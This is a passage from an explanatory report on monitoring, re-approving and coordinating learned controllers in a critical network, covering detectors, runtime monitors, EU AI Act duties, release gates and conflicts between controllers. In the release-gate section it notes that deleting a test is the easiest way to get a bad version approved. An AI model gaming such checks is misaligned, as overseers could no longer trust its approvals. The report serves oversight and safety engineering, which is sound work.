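Other detectors use a neural network's own uncertainty, or the distance between a new input and the training data in the network's internal representation. Both can fail badly. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2019) found that models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than those photographs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li et al., 2025) argues that the problem is more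 general. A network trained to distinguish cats from dogs may classify an aeroplane with confidence, because it has learned only what separates cats from dogs. These results concern images, but a controller's network likewise learns only what helped it earn its reward.

False alarms are a problem even for a good detector. Suppose that one 10-second interval in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and that the detector flags 95% of these but also 1% of familiar ones. It then raises about 86 false alarms a day and less than one correct one, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms are real. Waiting for three flags in a row would reduce false alarms to about one every four months if the errors were independent, but neighbouring intervals resemble each other, so the real improvement would be smaller. Waiting also delays every correct alarm by 20 seconds.

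A detector for unfamiliar inputs can flag harmless conditions and miss dangerous ones. For example, it could flag an unusually quiet holiday but miss a faulty counter stuck at an ordinary value. An alarm can therefore alert the operator to missing evidence, but the absence of an alarm doesn't show that the controller is safe.

### Checking temporal conditions during operation

The temporal-logic formulas written for the goals can also serve as monitors. Some can be decided only after a delay, because "always" and "eventually" refer to the future. Software can report that the daily limit of eight misses has been exceeded as soon as the ninth occurs, but it can't confirm before midnight that the limit was met. Until then, it can report how many more misses are allowed and warn staff when only two are left. A monitor for the ban on three misses in a row only has to count consecutive misses.

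A monitor can evaluate formulas about the past immediately. For example, H[10 s] φ means that φ has held throughout the last ten seconds. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) uses such formulas in a design for an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. Two neural networks estimate the aircraft's position. In simulations, one was more accurate overall but failed when dirt covered certain parts of the lens, while the other was less accurate but less sensitive to dirt.

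In a simplified example, the monitor may switch to the second network if all of these conditions hold:

1. Automatic steering is on.
2. The second network hasn't been active in the last 20 seconds.
3. The time is after 11:00.
4. The image has been blurred for at least ten seconds.

The time windows prevent rapid switching back and forth. If neither network is suitable, the monitor switches to a fallback. The monitor can also act early by checking whether the system is moving towards an unsafe region. The paper describes this design but does not measure how well the switching works.

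The example network needs similar protection against rapid switching. The operator could hand control to the fallback after three misses in a row, and return it to the learned controller only after the backlog has stayed below 10 units for ten minutes. If the same condition governed both switches, the network could alternate between the two controllers throughout a surge.

### Drift away from the operator's goal

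Dzeparoska, Tizghadam and Leon-Garcia (2024), in *Intent Assurance using LLMs guided by Intent Drift*, propose a way to measure intent drift, Clemm and colleagues' term for a gradual departure from a goal. Their software turns a goal into indicators with target values and calculates, for each indicator i,

δᵢ = measured value − target value

The overall distance from the goal is √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), and drift is the change in the differences over time.

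The distance can mislead when a target is a maximum. Suppose the typical emergency-call delay in four successive weeks is 42, 45, 49 and 53 milliseconds, against a limit of 50. The signed differences are −8, −5, −1 and 3, so the distances are 8, 5, 1 and 3. The distance shrinks over the first three weeks even though the service is getting worse. Engineers should plot the signed differences instead, because they rise every week and show the problem before the delay exceeds the limit.

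Adding indicators measured in different units, such as milliseconds and percentages, causes the same difficulty as combining robustness scores. Dzeparoska and colleagues also offer a method that avoids this, in which software grades each indicator as normal, warning or critical and the worst grade determines the overall result. In their example, processor use of 40–70% is normal, 71–80% is a warning and 85% is critical.

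None of these measurements shows whether the goal is still the right one. If emergency services begin sending video from ambulances, every indicator for voice calls may stay normal while crews struggle with frozen video. The operator will learn of this only by asking the people who use the network.

### The December 2025 guidance

In 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, from seven countries in all, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the computers and devices that monitor and drive physical equipment. The guidance sets out four principles: understand AI, consider whether a particular use is justified, establish governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. The table applies its main advice on monitoring and failsafes to the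 example network.

| Recommendation | In the example network |
|---|---|
| List the AI components and everything that relies on them | The controller, its demand forecast, and the equipment that carries out its divisions |
| Maintain a known good state, or thresholds for safe behaviour | A protected copy of every approved file, with the normal range of each signal |
| Log inputs and outputs, and make the AI's actions distinguishable from those of people and other machines | Every reading, proposed division and executed division, under the controller's own account |
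| Set thresholds for returning to non-AI control | A cumulative score of 12.5, or readings outside the tested range |
| Provide failsafes that revert to conventional automation or manual control | The fallback with 40 emergency units |
| Include AI failures, and ways to bypass or replace the AI, in safety and incident plans | A regular drill in which staff run the network without the controller |

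Staff can compare the system with a known good state and restore that state. This works if somebody has tampered with the software or installed a faulty update, but not if operating conditions have changed, because the old version was approved for the old conditions.

The log should record each division both before and after the filter corrects it. Otherwise, nobody can tell later whether the controller or the filter made a decision. At 500 bytes per interval, a day's log takes up about 4.3 megabytes, so limits on storage don't justify recording less.

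CISA also advises operators to compare a system's false positives with how often real events occur, the calculation that made the detector of unfamiliar inputs look poor. It warns that when AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice, which agrees with the cumulative-sum test result. It also says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Dzeparoska and colleagues use language models to choose corrective actions when a network drifts. An operator who follows CISA's guidance would not let such a tool change emergency capacity.

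Some of the advice concerns suppliers. Operators should be able to switch off AI features themselves, and contracts should require suppliers to disclose signs that a product may give bad advice or act inappropriately. A supplier may learn of a failure at another customer's site long before the same failure occurs in the operator's own network.

The guidance leaves the difficult choices to the operator. It gives no values for the thresholds at which conventional control should resume, and its worked example of monitoring is a maintenance tool that only reads data. It also recommends continually updating models with new data. After each update, the known good state is out of date until someone approves the new version.

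The guidance is voluntary. It doesn't create legal requirements or override existing ones, but an operator could write its recommendations into a contract with a supplier.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides monitoring duties for systems it classes as high-risk between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. An operator that builds its own controller is usually both. The relevant provisions are Article 12 on logs, Article 26 on use, Article 72 on monitoring by the provider and Article 73 on incidents.

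Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring and let the deployer monitor the system in use. The article lists specific contents only for certain biometric systems, so the provider and deployer must work out what a log of capacity decisions should contain.

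Under Article 26, the deployer must:

- use and monitor the system according to its instructions;
- make sure that input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- keep logs under its control for at least six months;
- suspend use, and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed;
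- report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities.

Six months of logs for the example network take up less than 0.8 gigabytes. Keeping them longer would be more useful, since comparing this winter's traffic with last winter's takes more than a year of records. The duty to suspend use of the controller is another reason to keep a working fallback, because the operator must still carry emergency calls during the suspension.

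Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and to check that the system still complies with the Act. Where relevant, the analysis must cover how the system interacts with other AI systems. The provider needs a written monitoring plan. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the plan by 2 September 2027, only three months before the main duties begin for infrastructure systems. The European Commission's *Recital 155* cites systems that continue to learn after deployment as one reason for such monitoring.

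Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred. A report is due immediately once the provider establishes a causal link with the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The latest dates run from when the provider, or where applicable the deployer, becomes aware of the incident:

| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
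| Widespread infringement, which harms people's collective interests across several member states | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

The word "irreversible" greatly narrows the two-day rule. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives examples such as damage that requires rebuilding physical infrastructure, contaminated water, and the loss of a substation that would take years to replace. If the example network's controller cut off emergency calls for ten hours, the disruption would be serious but probably reversible. If the disruption led to a death, even indirectly, the ten-day deadline would apply instead. If nobody yet knows whether a disruption is reversible, the draft advises sending an initial report within two days.

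Many infrastructure companies may have to report most incidents under laws other than Article 73. If the provider of an infrastructure system is already subject to equivalent EU reporting rules, Article 73 requires it to report only violations of fundamental rights. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, reads the draft guidance as applying this exception to critical infrastructure under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive. But the exception depends on the provider's own obligations, so a software supplier outside NIS2 might still have to report in full. The final guidance could settle this, but the Commission had not yet published it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

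Articles 12 and 26 apply to infrastructure systems from 2 December 2027, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for incident reporting. The rules that classify these systems as high-risk also begin to apply only in December 2027, so the reporting duty seems to have little practical effect on them before then, though a cautious provider would prepare earlier.

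After an incident, the provider must investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The European Commission's draft gives overwriting training data and modifying log files as examples. A controller that learns every night could destroy this evidence within hours, and so could staff who restore the approved version. The fallback should take over first. Staff should then stop the nightly learning and copy the parameters, data and logs before restoring the approved version.

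## Re-approving a controller that changes

Retraining a controller puts its approval in doubt, for a simple reason:

1. The tests and proofs concern version A.
2. The network now runs version B.
3. Evidence about one version does not apply to another.
4. Therefore, no evidence supports version B.

Premise 3 is slightly too strong. Retraining doesn't change the sensors, the filter or the radio equipment, so evidence about them still applies. But a proof about A's neural network doesn't cover B's, and further training can undo good behaviour, as it did in the video controller Pensieve. An operator can repeat all the work for every version, or base the approval on something that retraining doesn't change.

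### Three replies

One option is to approve the update procedure instead of each version. The operator then claims that any version the procedure releases is good enough. The tests must catch nearly all bad candidates, and the more often the procedure runs, the larger the share they must catch. Suppose 10% of retrained candidates are bad and the tests miss 5% of those, so one run in 200 releases a bad version. The chance of at least one bad release in a year is then 6% with monthly retraining and 84% with nightly.

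Nightly retraining also leaves too little time to collect evidence. A test of Goal 1 may need 21 days of traffic, but each version runs for only one day, so the approval has to depend on a simulator. If the software scores every candidate on the same recorded days, it will gradually favour versions that happen to suit those days.

Another reply is to base the safety claim on a filter that doesn't change. This works for Goal 2, whichever version of the controller proposes the division. But the barrier condition that protects Goal 1 assumes that at most 30 units arrive per interval, and a change in the network can break that assumption even if the filter and its proof stay the same. For example, if 38 units arrive when the backlog is 20, the filter with γ = 1 accepts an allocation of 25 units, and the backlog reaches 33, above its limit of 25.

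Retraining can also weaken the evidence that the fallback controller works. For example, engineers may have tested the fallback with version A, but version B switches off more radio equipment.

The remaining reply limits how far behaviour may move from the approved version. Let π_A(s) and π_B(s) be the emergency units that the two versions give in state s. The condition is

|π_B(s) − π_A(s)| ≤ δ for every state s in the operating envelope

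Suppose the backlog proof requires at least 30 emergency units when the backlog is above 10, and at least 20 otherwise. If A always gives at least 33 in the first case and δ is 3, B gives at least 30. The filter guarantees the 20 units in the second case, so the proof also holds for B.

To show that an update stays within the limit in every state, an engineer needs a verifier that can compare two neural networks. A limit on the average change is much weaker. An average of 0.1 units over a day permits a change of 40 units in 21 intervals, possibly the 21 right after an accident. The engineer also has to measure change from the approved version, because ten nightly updates of 3 units each can add up to 30. The main drawback is that the limit blocks large improvements as well as large mistakes. If emergency calls begin to need 15 more units every evening, a controller whose allocation may change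 by only 3 units can't provide them.

A distance limit therefore works for fine-tuning, and a fixed filter can enforce limits on the controller's own output. Re-approving larger changes depends on the quality of the update procedure.

### Frozen, retrained or always learning

| Arrangement | When parameters change | What a person can approve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen controller | Never in service | The exact version | The network changes and the controller doesn't |
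| Periodic retraining with a release gate | Every few months | Each version before it takes over | An outdated version stays in use until the new one passes |
| Learning in operation | Every few seconds or minutes | The learning method, the filter and any distance limit | No version lasts long enough to test |

Freezing the controller makes premise 2 false, because the network still runs version A. But the evidence can still go out of date, because the network may have changed since the tests.

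Learning in operation creates a further problem if the controller has to experiment. Reinforcement learning finds better actions partly by trying actions that look worse. If the example network's controller experiments in 1% of intervals, it does so 86 times a day. If one experiment in ten slows emergency calls past 50 milliseconds, experiments alone use up the daily allowance of eight misses. A controller that learned only from actions it would have chosen anyway would avoid this problem, but it would discover little about the alternatives.

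Continual learning is easier to accept in a forecasting model that only informs staff, because the software can measure each error minutes later and a bad forecast does not move equipment by itself. For a controller that handles emergency calls, periodic retraining with a release gate (a fixed series of checks that each new version must pass) seems better.

### A release gate after a new hospital

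Suppose a hospital opens in the area the example network serves. Version A was approved on the assumption that at most 30 units of emergency traffic arrive per interval, but up to 38 now arrive on busy evenings. Engineers retrain the controller on the new traffic and obtain version B.

The operator revises the fallback first, because its 40 units used to reduce any backlog by at least 10 per interval and now may reduce it by only 2. The operator sets a new assumed maximum of 40 arriving units and raises the fallback to 50, which restores the old margin. The remaining capacity still covers the minimums of 15 units for telemetry and 30 for public data. However, the backlog can now grow by 20 in one interval if a learned controller gives emergency calls only 20 units, so the fallback has to take over when a reading exceeds 5 instead of 15. Staff can check this arithmetic in an afternoon. Until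 version B is ready, the fallback runs the network during the evening peaks and version A runs it at other times.

Version B then goes through four steps, with a sign-off before each new step:

1. **Repeat of earlier tests.** Engineers freeze version B, record its digital fingerprint and training data, and run every test that A passed. They redo the proofs with 40 arriving units in place of 30, and add tests for the hospital's traffic.
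2. **Shadow running.** Version B receives the same live readings as the approved controller and computes divisions that the network doesn't carry out. Engineers examine the largest disagreements and count how often the filter would have corrected B.
3. **Limited release.** Version B controls the network for four hours on weekday mornings, with engineers on duty. If that goes well, it takes over the evening peaks.
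4. **Rollback.** If B misses the delay target in three intervals in a row, the fallback takes over and staff withdraw B.

During shadow running, another controller chooses the divisions, and the measured delays result from its choices. Engineers therefore have to estimate B's delays by replaying the traffic in a simulator. Shadow running also can't reveal a backlog that B's own choices would have created.

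Limited release removes this weakness only for the hours it covers. Ten mornings of four hours contain 240 ten-minute blocks. If none fails, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1.2% of such blocks would fail. The engineer learns little from this about evenings, when the hospital is busiest.

To roll back to version A, staff need to restore its parameters, sensor settings and filter as one set, because version A may expect inputs in a different format. They should practise this before the limited release. Version A is also no longer suitable for evening peaks, so a rollback during a peak has to end with the fallback in control.

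### Why passing the old tests is not enough

Version A is the one that can't cope with the hospital, yet it passes every old test. Passing those tests therefore doesn't show that a candidate can cope with the hospital.

Let w be the share of intervals with conditions outside the old operating envelope. The miss rate in service is

p = (1 − w) × p_old + w × p_new

where p_old and p_new are the miss rates in old and new conditions. The old tests limit only p_old. Suppose that hospital peaks take up 2% of the day, or about 173 intervals, and that B misses the delay target in 10% of them. The network then misses about 17 intervals a day, twice its allowance, even if B scored perfectly on the old tests.

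To meet Goal 1, B must miss no more than 5% of peak intervals, even if it never misses at other times. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 59 independent trials without a failure. If conditions last for ten minutes at a time, the peaks provide about three trials a day, so the shadow run needs about 20 days to collect enough traffic. With two weeks of morning release and 20 days of evening release, the gate takes nearly eight weeks.

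A good controller may also fail an old test. Version B keeps more capacity ready for emergency calls in the evening, so on the old traffic it might use 8% more energy than the hindsight optimum, when the goal allows only 5%. The operator then has to update the test. Someone should sign off on that change and record the reason, because deleting a test is the easiest way to get a bad version approved.

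Three weeks of new traffic won't show the whole new envelope either. They may not include a flu season or a large accident. Engineers can use the hospital's plans, such as its number of ambulances, to build harder tests than the traffic so far has provided.

### What counts as a substantial modification

After a "substantial modification", the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, which demonstrates that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* covers changes to a system already on the market or in service that were not foreseen or planned in the provider's initial assessment. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), such a change is substantial if it affects compliance with those requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. CERRE is a European research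 centre on regulation whose members include Apple and Microsoft.

Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a change to a system that continues to learn isn't a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the provider must also have assessed the change at that time.

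The exception therefore depends on what the provider wrote before the system was first used. A usable plan for the example network would state which data engineers may use, the largest emergency traffic it covers, the steps of the release gate and the results that stop a release. A plan to "retrain when traffic changes" would specify almost none of this. If the provider's plan covered up to 40 arriving units, version B is probably a planned change. If it covered only 30, B falls outside it, and the provider has to decide whether the change affects compliance.

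It is unclear whether routine retraining without such a plan counts as a substantial modification. CERRE gives the example of recruitment software that a company retrains on the last twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift its performance across demographic groups. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026. Providers choose how broadly to define the initial assessment, so they have an incentive to list as many future changes as they can. For critical infrastructure under Annex III, Article 43 prescribes internal control, so the provider assesses its own plan and no outside body checks it.

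CERRE cites the Commission's guide to EU product rules, under which a new assessment doesn't have to repeat tests of aspects that the modification didn't affect. In the example network, the sensors and logs could therefore avoid new tests, but the neural network probably couldn't, since retraining can change its behaviour in any state.

A modification can be substantial even if the parameters stay the same. CERRE's list of changes that may alter a system's risks includes changes to safeguards and to human oversight, such as a new safety threshold. A controller's purpose can also change. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, software that only optimises performance isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A controller that divides capacity among public-data users might therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, but would probably come under them if the operator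 extended it to emergency calls.

A planned change to one system can also degrade another. In a hypothetical case from CERRE, a supplier recalibrates software that scores the risks of surgery, as its change plan allows. The scores become more accurate for elderly patients, but a separate ward alarm that uses the scores to set its thresholds may get worse. Recalibrating the demand forecast in the example network would create the same problem. The operator should therefore repeat the relevant tests after a change to any important input.

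An operator that substantially modifies a controller it bought becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The 2026 regulation requires the original supplier to help by sharing documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. Under the same regulation, an infrastructure system under Annex III that enters service before 2 December 2027 generally comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they change. Other operators have a reason to leave an old controller unchanged, even when it no longer suits the network.

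### Medical devices and aviation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which resembles the planned changes in the EU AI Act. According to the FDA's final guidance of December 2024, a plan describes the intended modifications, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, though changes outside the plan may need one. The main difference from the EU's rules for infrastructure is that a regulator reviews the plan before anyone uses it.

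Aviation is more restrictive. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) covers models that finish learning before approval and excludes learning in operation. A manufacturer can still collect data in service and retrain a model on the ground, but the retrained model is a change to the approved design. The example network's release gate would fit this approach better than a controller that updates itself between decisions.

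### Certification renewed in use

*Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes replacing a single yes-or-no decision with a list of permitted uses and contexts that changes as evidence accumulates. Testing has three stages. Early tests use models and controlled settings, transitional tests are designed to find failures in difficult real conditions, and confirmatory tests monitor the system in its permitted uses. A project can return to an earlier stage if an assumption proves wrong. In the example network, the hospital could end version A's approval for evening peaks but keep it for the rest of the day.

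Their worked example is a delivery drone that shares an area with a ground robot. If the drone loses its radio link, it lands where it is, and the mission fails if it lands on the robot. The designers first assume that the chance of losing the link at each step equals the chance of regaining it. Under this assumption, a model checker calculates that the drone succeeds at least about 93% of the time. If tests show that the two chances differ, the designers recalculate and might then permit flights only where the chance of losing the link is at most 15%, which could allow suburbs but exclude a city centre. In a city with safe landing places on roofs, the drone can avoid the robot whatever the two chances are, though it may have to wait a long time.

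The example was calculated on a simplified grid, without flying a drone. Bakirtzis and colleagues also go too far in claiming that certification has ensured safe behaviour once testing and modelling agree, since the two can agree because both omit the same event.

In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues call a system self-certifying if it checks whether it is still within the bounds of its original certification. They don't expect it to certify itself again. The system compares a description of its own components with a list of safety conditions from the certification documents. Engineers would initially write the monitors for these conditions by hand, because extracting the conditions automatically from long, informal documents is difficult.

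In an example from Fisher and colleagues, a drone must report its status to its user at least once a second. The drone's description of itself defines a working antenna as one that can both send and receive. When the antenna is damaged, a monitor infers that the drone can't send and reports a violation. This doesn't follow from the definition, because the antenna may have lost only the ability to receive. Fisher and colleagues let a separate decision-making component consider this possibility before it chooses another way to communicate or an emergency landing. The drone example is hypothetical. In the example network, such a monitor could report that 38 units had arrived when the approval assumed at most 30, but people would still have to approve version B.

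A live assurance case connects the argument for a system's safety to data from its operation. Denney, Pai and Habli proposed this in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), using an example from aviation. For the example network, software could link the claim "at most 30 units arrive per interval" to the traffic counter. When 38 arrive, it would mark the claim as false and flag the backlog proof, the filter's minimum and the fallback's threshold, which all depend on it. Engineers would then know which evidence to renew in the first step of the release gate. The method can't flag a claim that nobody wrote down, such as a minimum for telemetry.

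Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues built a working version, described in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2018), and tried it on a simulated underwater vehicle and a currency-trading system. When conditions changed, such as when one of the vehicle's sensors slowed down, the software used a model checker to find a new configuration that met the requirements, and added the result to the assurance case. The software could do this during operation because it chose among configurations of a small, explicit model. A retrained neural network has no such model, and verifying it again could take hours or fail to finish, as the results for network controllers showed.

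## When several controllers share one infrastructure

An operator that has approved two controllers separately may reason as follows:

1. The controller that divides capacity meets its own goal.
2. The controller that saves energy meets its own goal.
3. Therefore, the network meets the operator's goals.

Each controller changes the conditions in which the others work, so the network can fail even if the operator's goals are consistent.

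### A collapse within a minute

Suppose the operator of the example network moves energy saving to a second controller. The first controller, the allocator, now divides whatever capacity is switched on. It reserves 30 units for emergency calls, gives 15 to telemetry and leaves the rest for public data. Its goal is to give public data at least 30 units whenever at least 75 are on (30 + 15 + 30).

The energy controller switches off 10 idle units after any interval in which traffic uses less than 70% of the capacity that is on. It must never switch off a unit in use or leave fewer than 50 units on.

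One evening, emergency calls use 5 of their 30 units, telemetry uses all 15 and public data uses 55. Together they use 75% of the 100 units, so the energy controller does nothing. Then public demand drops to 35 units for 20 seconds.

| Interval | Units on | Public data wants | Public data carried | Total in use | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 35 | 35 | 55 | 55% |
| 2 | 90 | 35 | 35 | 55 | 61% |
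| 3 | 80 | 55 | 35 | 55 | 69% |
| 4 | 70 | 55 | 25 | 45 | 64% |
| 5 | 60 | 55 | 15 | 35 | 58% |
| 6 | 50 | 55 | 5 | 25 | 50% |

Public demand recovers in the third interval, but the allocator has only 35 units left for it and holds back the rest of the traffic. The energy controller measures use, not demand, so it switches off more units. The allocator then holds back more traffic, and use falls again. A rule that switched equipment back on when use exceeded 90% would never take effect, because the 25 emergency units that are always idle keep use below that level.

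Both controllers meet their own goals throughout, yet public data gets less than the operator's minimum of 30 units from the fourth interval on. Emergency calls are also at risk, because an accident could now require 60 emergency units when only 50 are on, and restarting equipment takes three intervals.

A test could easily miss this failure. If the lull had lasted 10 seconds instead of 20, the energy controller would have stopped at 90 units, where traffic uses 72% of capacity. Below about 83 units, the idle reserve alone exceeds 30% of capacity, and the decline continues regardless of public demand.

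### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

Open radio networks let an operator combine control apps from different suppliers. The O-RAN Alliance, which writes the specifications for these networks, recognises three types of conflict between apps. *PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) explains them in terms of what the apps control and what engineers can observe. In a direct conflict, two apps set the same parameter. In an indirect conflict, they set different parameters that affect each other or the same performance measure, and engineers can observe the dependency. An implicit conflict is the same except that nobody can observe the dependency.

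The examples and detection methods below come from Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz's *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) and their later work.

| Type | Example | How software detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Two apps request different transmit power for the same mast | It compares requests for the same parameter and mast |
| Indirect | One app tilts an antenna, and more calls drop, which another app is supposed to prevent | When a measure worsens, it looks for a recent change to a parameter known to affect that measure |
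| Implicit | One app moves phones to neighbouring masts while another cuts the power of those masts | A measure worsens after a change that has no known link to it |

Software can catch a direct conflict before the commands reach the equipment, but the methods for the other two types respond only after service has worsened. The collapse in the example network is an indirect conflict, because engineers know that switching off capacity leaves less for public data.

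Wadud and colleagues find the official definitions unclear, particularly the difference between indirect and implicit conflicts. *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (2025) gives the example of an app that changes a mast's bandwidth and so alters the capacity that another app divides. It calls this conflict implicit, although engineers can easily observe the dependency. Under the *PACIFISTA* definition, a conflict stops being implicit once somebody discovers and records the link. An operator's count of implicit conflicts therefore depends partly on how well its engineers know the network.

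The number of possible interactions also grows quickly. Wadud and colleagues estimate that 20 apps sharing five parameters produce about 10,000 combinations to check in every control interval. The neural networks they trained to classify conflicts were 3.2 times faster than fixed rules and nearly perfectly accurate. However, much of the data came from a generator that also supplied the correct labels, so high accuracy on it doesn't show that the networks would find a dependency nobody had thought of.

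### Tests of conflict handling

Controllers with conflicting goals can prevent each other from achieving them. Brach del Prever and colleagues ran one control app that maximised data rates and another that saved energy by using less radio capacity. Each app kept undoing the other's changes. With both running, the data rate was about half what the first app achieved alone, and the network used more capacity than with the energy app alone.

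A simple priority rule can stop such oscillation. *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested one with three phones and real radio transmission. Two apps divided capacity between two groups of users every ten seconds, one favouring priority users and the other an equal split. Over ten runs without conflict handling, the standard deviation of data rates averaged 3.0 megabits per second. In ten runs where software rejected the second app's conflicting commands, it fell to 0.65. The rule stabilised the network by ignoring one app whenever the two disagreed, so it suits only cases where one goal should always take precedence.

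*Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) tested a more selective method in a simulation with 13 masts and 117 phones. One app raised transmit power to improve coverage, and another lowered it to save energy. For each conflict, the software predicted the weakest signal, with a margin of error based on past predictions. It let both commands through if even the worst case stayed above the limit, and intervened if even the best case fell below it. Otherwise it waited for up to a second.

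| Method | Decisions with signal below the limit |
|---|---|
| No conflict handling | 92.8% |
| Fixed priority for coverage | 78.5% |
| Prediction with a margin of error | 58.2% |

The new method also used slightly less energy than the other two, but the signal was still too weak in more than half of the decisions. In 30 cases, even blocking every power cut would not have met the limit. The claim that the method intervened 30% less often than fixed priority also overstates the difference, because it leaves out the power cuts that the software withholds while it waits. Counting those as interventions reduces the difference to about 5%.

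There is less evidence on the other two types. In *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026) ran one app that divided a mast's capacity among three services and others that guaranteed one phone in each service 40% of the mast's capacity. In 17 minutes, their detector recorded 147 direct conflicts, in which a phone's guarantee exceeded its service's share, and 49 indirect ones, in which the three guarantees added up to 120% of capacity. These numbers mostly reflect the design of the test, since each round of guarantees produced three direct conflicts and one indirect one. The detector also labelled 11 oscillations as implicit conflicts, but Sinha and colleagues caution that changing traffic could have caused them. They did not measure whether the conflicts harmed the phones' service.

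### RAND's simulated grid

Interactions are harder to list when dozens of companies make decisions on the same power grid. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, studies this case with a mathematical game in which some players generate power and others buy it for consumers. Each player has its own costs or revenue, and all lose when supply and demand don't match.

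At each step, the simulation picks one player at random to change its output or consumption. The player chooses action a with probability

P(a) = exp(T × u(a)) / Σ exp(T × u(a′))

where u is the player's payoff, T sets how strongly it favours high payoffs, and the sum covers every action a′ it considers. Good actions are more likely, but a player sometimes makes a bad choice. Players with AI consider every possible action, while those without it consider only actions close to their current one.

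The researchers gave AI to one, three, six, ten or twelve players of each kind, and to six players of only one kind. They ran each setting 50 times for 1,000 steps. Total welfare rose steadily with few AI players. With more, it rose faster at first, but a growing number of runs then fell to a much worse state. AI players choose from the full range of actions, so a bad choice can be very large, and the next player may be unable to compensate for it. Players without AI make smaller mistakes, which others can correct.

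The paper is inconsistent about where the decline began. Its graphs show stable results with three AI players of each kind and instability with six, but one sentence gives six as the stable number. The paper's conclusion that the grid did best when AI players were a minority is too vague to use as a limit for a real grid.

RAND's summary article describes "thousands of simulations of a working power grid". The paper's main settings come to 1,400 runs (four AI capabilities × seven patterns of adoption × 50 repeats), and the grid existed only as equations. The decline appeared with a wider choice of actions but not with the other three capabilities (faster decisions, more reliable communication and a stronger preference for the best action). The players don't learn, so the result concerns the range of actions, regardless of what software chooses them.

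The model leaves out overloaded lines and cascading failures, and Tapia and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce the earlier study they based it on. The paper had not been formally peer reviewed. But the paper's explanation is plausible and supports limiting how far a controller may move in one step. In a further simulation, restricting AI players to nearby actions prevented the collapse, although welfare ended lower than with only a few unrestricted AI players. Small steps can still add up, as the energy controller's did in the example network.

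### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

Ordinary programmed software can also fail through interaction. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage at its data centres in Northern Virginia on 19 and 20 October 2025. DynamoDB is a database that many other services depend on, and software finds it through DNS, which translates names into network addresses.

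One program, the Planner, regularly produced new lists of addresses for DynamoDB. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently put those lists into effect, so that the service could survive the loss of one copy. The failure took four steps:

1. One Enactor checked that its list was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusual delays.
2. A second Enactor put a much newer list into effect and started deleting old ones.
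3. The first Enactor, relying on its outdated check, replaced the new list with its old one.
4. The second Enactor deleted that old list, which left DynamoDB without any addresses.

Checking for newer lists and deleting old ones are each sensible rules, but together they left the system in a state that none of the Enactors could repair. Engineers had to restore the addresses by hand and finished at 2:25 a.m., more than two and a half hours after the failure began.

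Later that morning, a second interaction removed working capacity. Automatic health checks tested new servers before their network settings had arrived. The checks alternately failed and passed, so the software kept taking healthy equipment out of service and putting it back. This overloaded the checking system, which triggered automatic transfers that removed more capacity. Engineers ended this part of the outage by switching off the transfers. AWS later said it will limit how much capacity one load balancer (a component that spreads traffic across servers) can remove when checks fail. The energy controller in the example network needs a similar limit.

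### Contracts between controllers

The main remedy is to write a contract for each controller that states what it assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. An engineer then checks that each controller's assumptions follow from the other controllers' guarantees or from known facts, and that the guarantees together achieve the operator's goals.

| Controller | Assumes | Guarantees |
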